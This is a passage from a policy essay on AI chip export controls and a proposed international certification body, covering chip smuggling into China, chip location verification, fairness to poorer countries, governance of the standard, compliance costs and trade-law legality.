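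SemiAnalysis compares the chips that leave factories with the data centres that companies report outside China, and finds too few data centres to account for the chips. Only its subscribers can see most of the underlying data. The public evidence is in trade statistics, where China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China lists the country where a server was made and Taiwan lists the country it was shipped to. An ordinary server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China.

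The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers, which would draw about 280 megawatts at 10.2 kilowatts each. The public figures therefore support less than a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. Earlier years may account for some of the rest, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States, but those parts of the estimate depend on the firm's private data.

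An independent estimate for a single year is lower and very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At H100 power, the middle estimate is equivalent to about 180 megawatts. This estimate and the higher one could both be right if smuggling grew quickly or continued at that rate for several years.

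A single case of suspected diversion can be very large. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, over concerns about diversion to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). A listing is not a court's finding of guilt, but if the suspicion is correct, officials acted only after billions of dollars' worth of chips had left the factory.

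None of these figures includes rented chips, which gave Chinese companies computing power without smuggling. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Checking where chips are

An exporter could find diverted chips sooner if the chips could prove their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

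distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a chip replies to that server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres and so cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the connection may just be poor. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline, so the exporter would have to treat a missing reply as a warning and send someone to check. Timing also cannot show who is renting the chip.

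The IAIO could use such checks to keep its proposed ownership registry up to date. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to rivals, as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act, described in American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, would restrict remote use of advanced chips. On 3 December 2026, *The Washington Sun* reported that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill and that lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval.

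### Did the controls leave China short of compute?

China has much less computing power than the United States, though it is hard to say how much of the difference the controls caused. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers working with Epoch AI, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have kept more of their machines secret than American owners did. American companies were also spending more on data centres before the controls began.

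*The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet replace the Nvidia chips it rents. It also suggests that after four years of controls, Moonshot still had enough foreign computing power for a major release about every six months.

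The quality of Chinese models is a poor measure of China's chip shortage, partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States also never tried to cut off China's chip supply completely, since Nvidia was still shipping China hundreds of thousands of chips in the first half of 2026. An IAIO refusal that also covered weaker chips might hurt more, but it would also make smuggling more profitable.

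In the joining condition, p_u was therefore well above zero for China, a rich country with many trading partners and its own chip industry. A poorer state would have fewer ways around a refusal. The IAIO might also do better at stopping resale, because the countries that chips pass through, such as Malaysia and Singapore, could lose their own certificates if they allowed it. Under US rules, those countries risked little by allowing resale until November 2026.

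### Can a state that complies count on supply?

The record on p_c is worse. A government that began aligning its export controls in response to the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 would have gained nothing, because the United States withdrew the larger allocation four months later. In less than two years, Malaysia and Singapore went from a planned cap to no cap and then to a licence requirement, and their own regulation of AI did not affect any of these decisions.

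The last change had effects almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro said they could not deliver servers that customers there had already ordered. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. Although a licence requirement is formally milder than a ban, it may have the same effect on a buyer waiting for servers.

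It is not settled which part of the US government writes the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. A foreign government trying to predict its chip supply has to follow several US agencies, Congress and the president.

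An international standard would be harder to change overnight than a US regulation. But a certificate would be necessary, not sufficient, so each exporter could still add or drop its own tests, and much of this uncertainty would remain. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a state needs the terms to last. If the terms have an 80% chance of surviving each year, the chance that they survive three years is 0.8³, or about 0.51. With V = 100, C = 20 and p_u = 0.1, the expected gain from a certificate is about 41, which is more than C, so the state still joins. If smuggling and rented chips raise p_u to 0.35, the gain falls to about 16, which is less than C, and the state stays out.

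## Who would be excluded, and would it be fair?

Most countries have very few AI chips, so restricting access would mainly determine whether they ever get many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

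Estimates of China's share depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI suggests elsewhere that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share from 5% to about 7.5%, which would close half the gap.

AI data-centre capacity will probably become more concentrated in a few countries. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) found that the United States had 67% of the world's capacity in 2024, measured by power. They project that it will have 73% in 2030, when the ten largest national markets would together have 93%. Their inventory relies on public documents, so it may miss sites in secretive countries, and companies may never build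 some of the data centres they have announced.

Outside the leading countries, it matters more whether a country has any chips at all. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides countries into those whose public cloud can train AI models, those whose cloud is better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries with no public AI cloud. In a later census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers checked the data centres of nine large cloud companies and found AI chips in only 33 countries. Of these, 24 had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that this method shows which types of chip a country has but not how many. It also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers.

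Africa has more than 140 data centres of all kinds, mostly in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). African companies and researchers have had to rent much of their computing power from Europe or the United States. In much of West and Central Africa, where blackouts happen daily, certification alone would not bring large data centres.

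The main danger for these countries is losing rented compute, because data centres in certified states would have to turn away unlicensed firms. A country that has always rented would lose most of its compute unless certified states agreed to license its firms.

Hosting data centres only partly protects a country from losing access to chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Through those companies, the US government could restrict the use of chips that had already left the country.

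### Refusing, failing and being turned away

A government might reject the standard because it doesn't want foreign auditors or hopes to attract companies that dislike regulation. The restriction is meant to pressure such governments. They have little justification for complaining if the standard is reasonable and they had a say in it, although their citizens would lose access to the chips too.

Other governments would accept the standard but could not pay for the lawyers, engineers and inspectors it requires. Excluding them would do little for safety while they have no large AI developers. But exempting them completely would be risky, because a company could then build a large data centre in a country unable to supervise it.

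The hardest case to defend is a state that earns the certificate but still gets no chips because an exporter refuses to sell to it for strategic reasons. That state would have taken on the full burden of regulation without the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

Few countries outside the European Union seem ready to qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the 19 countries legally required developers to evaluate their models. Trager and colleagues' sketch of a standard includes such evaluations, so all 19 would need new legislation. If refusals began at once, the restriction would affect governments that had never rejected the standard. New applicants would therefore need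 a lead time, like the one Trager and colleagues propose for members' trade laws.

### Who would write the standard?

The governments that control the chip supply chain would have great influence over the standard, because it would have little force without their enforcement. Their choice of compute threshold, for example, would greatly affect who is covered. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals to regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed reaches 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days, while reaching 10²⁵ in the same time takes 10,000 of them. The lower threshold would therefore cover a university laboratory with one such chip, while the higher one would cover only well-funded developers.

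Poorer countries have reason to expect that others will make such choices for them. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American, the rest were high-income, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

Trager and colleagues respond by proposing an IAIO board with members from states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. But they expect powerful states to stay out unless given extra influence, so they suggest weighted votes, permanent seats or decisions by consensus, which tends to favour the powerful in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is a better model for the weaker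 states. It gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic chambers, and an IAIO could give states without frontier AI a similar bloc.

Board seats would help these states shape the standard, but exporters would still issue the licences, and the board could not force the United States to ship chips. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper from the Portulans Institute, warns that whoever controls the compute can disregard other countries' rules if those countries have no alternative. It proposes that weaker countries pool computing capacity. Within the IAIO, exporters could also promise to supply certified states, or at least to justify each refusal to the board. The US government would probably resist even the weaker promise in China's case.

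### What would compliance cost a poor state?

Much of the cost of regulating AI is fixed. A country needs a law, trained inspectors and secure computers for companies' secrets whether it has two data centres or two hundred. If a competent regulator cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of the output of a $10 billion economy, but 0.001% of the output of a $2 trillion one.

The IAIO's monitoring service is a fairly good answer to this problem, because a country that used it would not need to build a technical agency, keep it up to date or protect its data. Spreading the work over many countries should make each inspection cheaper. The IAIO could also send experts to train local officials. Trager and colleagues cite Kyrgyzstan, where a 2016 audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization led to training by experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US, and to donated courses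 in France, Britain and Singapore.

The service has a political drawback, though, because poor states would open their companies to international inspectors while the United States and China inspected their own. Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a similar imbalance, because they verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

A bad assessment can be expensive for a country. When the Financial Action Task Force puts a country on its "grey list" for weak controls on money laundering, banks and investors become more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Some of that drop may reflect troubles that led to the listing, but even half of it would be a heavy penalty for a country whose main failing is a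 shortage of trained officials.

After years of complaints, the Task Force changed its procedure in October 2024. It now focuses its reviews on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and gives the least developed countries two years to improve before a full review. The IAIO could go further and let uncertified poor countries buy small numbers of chips. The abandoned US Diffusion Rule had a similar allowance of about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year. That would be enough for hospitals and universities, but the IAIO would also need to cap each country's total, or a developer could collect chips through several buyers.

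### Safety as a cover for other aims

Reactions to US controls suggest how governments would respond if they suspected an AI safety rule served other purposes. When the United States published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the limits on some EU members and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule put ten of the 27 members in its top tier and 17 in the middle one, a division that AI regulation did not explain, since the same EU AI Act applied to all of them.

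China makes the broader accusation that the US is "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. An embassy spokesman called on Washington to stop doing so in July 2026, as US senators prepared to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has used its own exports in the same way, but its complaint has some merit, because the stated aim of the US controls is to preserve a strategic lead. If the same governments later refused chips in the name of an international standard, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that the aim had changed.

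That month, delegates at a Shanghai AI conference warned that a fragmented world could cut off emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich countries (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The warning serves China's interests because China would like to be the alternative supplier, but it cannot yet fill that role for many countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

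Older regimes have faced the same suspicion. Developing countries have complained for decades that the Nuclear Suppliers Group obstructs the peaceful nuclear trade that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them. In 2008, under US pressure, the group exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get civilian technology saw India get it without giving them up. An exporter that quietly sold chips to an uncertified ally would damage the IAIO in the same way.

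In July 2021, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told his party that the government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. Pakistan had by then completed 26 of the 27 steps in its original action plan, and its government called the remark proof that the process was political. Jaishankar was boasting to his own party, so the remark is weak evidence of how the Task Force decides, but it shows how easily a rival can discredit a technical assessment by claiming credit for it.

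Exporters may also have a commercial motive for excluding others. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the current shortage gives the United States more leverage over chip sales and more reason to steer chips to their most valuable uses. When American companies would buy every chip refused to a foreign customer, a refusal costs Nvidia almost nothing and helps the customer's competitors. This makes the restriction easier to enforce, but it also gives exporting states an interest in others failing the audit. Using auditors from countries that don't export chips and publishing the findings would reduce the suspicion that countries were failed for commercial reasons.

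### A club of allies, and an offer to share

A small group of friendly states could avoid much of the bargaining by writing its own standard. Trager and colleagues expect such a club to form faster and share sensitive information more readily, but warn that it would have less legitimacy and that other states would be less likely to follow its rules. They would allow both a club and a global regime, with minimum rules for all members and stricter ones among allies. They accept that the global regime may have to start small.

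Starting with a small club is riskier for chips than for most other goods. If the four governments that control most of the chip supply formed a club, they would have little need to offer later members a real say. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the club was rejecting them on safety grounds or because they weren't allies.

"Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal in *Lawfare*, tries to make a club more acceptable by offering benefits to outsiders. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using export controls to keep non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Because sharing is one of the three central commitments, a club that only withheld chips would be breaking its own terms. Trager and colleagues also want the IAIO or a separate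 body to share safe AI technology.

The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Such sharing carries risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sharing AI can be safer if members offer access to a model over the internet, because they can monitor its use and cut it off. But recipients would then depend on the club even more than if they owned chips.

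The amount shared would also have to be large. Cassava Technologies plans five data centres in Africa with support from Nvidia and Google. It expects them to meet only a fraction of the continent's needs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

### Would the restriction be legal?

Several of these complaints correspond to legal tests in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids members to ban exports, so restricting chip exports would require an exception. One exception covers measures "necessary" to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised trade barriers.

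Trager and colleagues list four considerations that World Trade Organization (WTO) judges weigh when deciding whether a measure is necessary.

| Consideration | How it applies to withholding chips |
|---|---|
| Importance of the aim | Preventing serious harm from AI should easily qualify |
| Contribution to the aim | Smuggling, substitutes and downloadable models weaken the case |
| Restriction of trade | A complete refusal is about as restrictive as a measure can be |
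| Milder alternatives | Exporters could instead approve single data centres that accept inspection |

They think the restriction would probably pass if it actually reduces the risks, partly because it would rest on an agreed international standard. That may be too optimistic, given the milder alternatives. If a data centre in an uncertified country let IAIO inspectors in and obeyed the standard, an exporter would have to explain why it still refused the whole country. Its best reason would be that no local regulator could punish the operator for breaking the rules later.

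A club would have a weaker defence, because the WTO agreement on technical standards favours international standards but treats a standards body as international only if all WTO members can join.

The closest precedent is a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 1998. The judges accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States demanded essentially its own methods and had given some countries three years to adapt and others four months. After the US government agreed to accept other programmes that worked comparably well, it won a second case in 2001. The dispute was about imports, but it suggests that certifying countries can be lawful if the certifier is flexible and gives everyone a fair chance to comply. Giving countries lead time and technical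 help would therefore strengthen the IAIO's legal position as well as its moral one. If an exporter refused chips to a certified state without explanation, that state would have a strong claim of arbitrary discrimination.

The exporter would probably defend itself with the GATT's security exception, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in circumstances such as war or an international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges may check whether those circumstances exist, but the United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

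China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security, and by early 2025 the case had not reached a panel. Even a Chinese victory might have had no effect, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A certified state that was wrongly refused chips would face the same obstacle unless the IAIO had its own appeals process.
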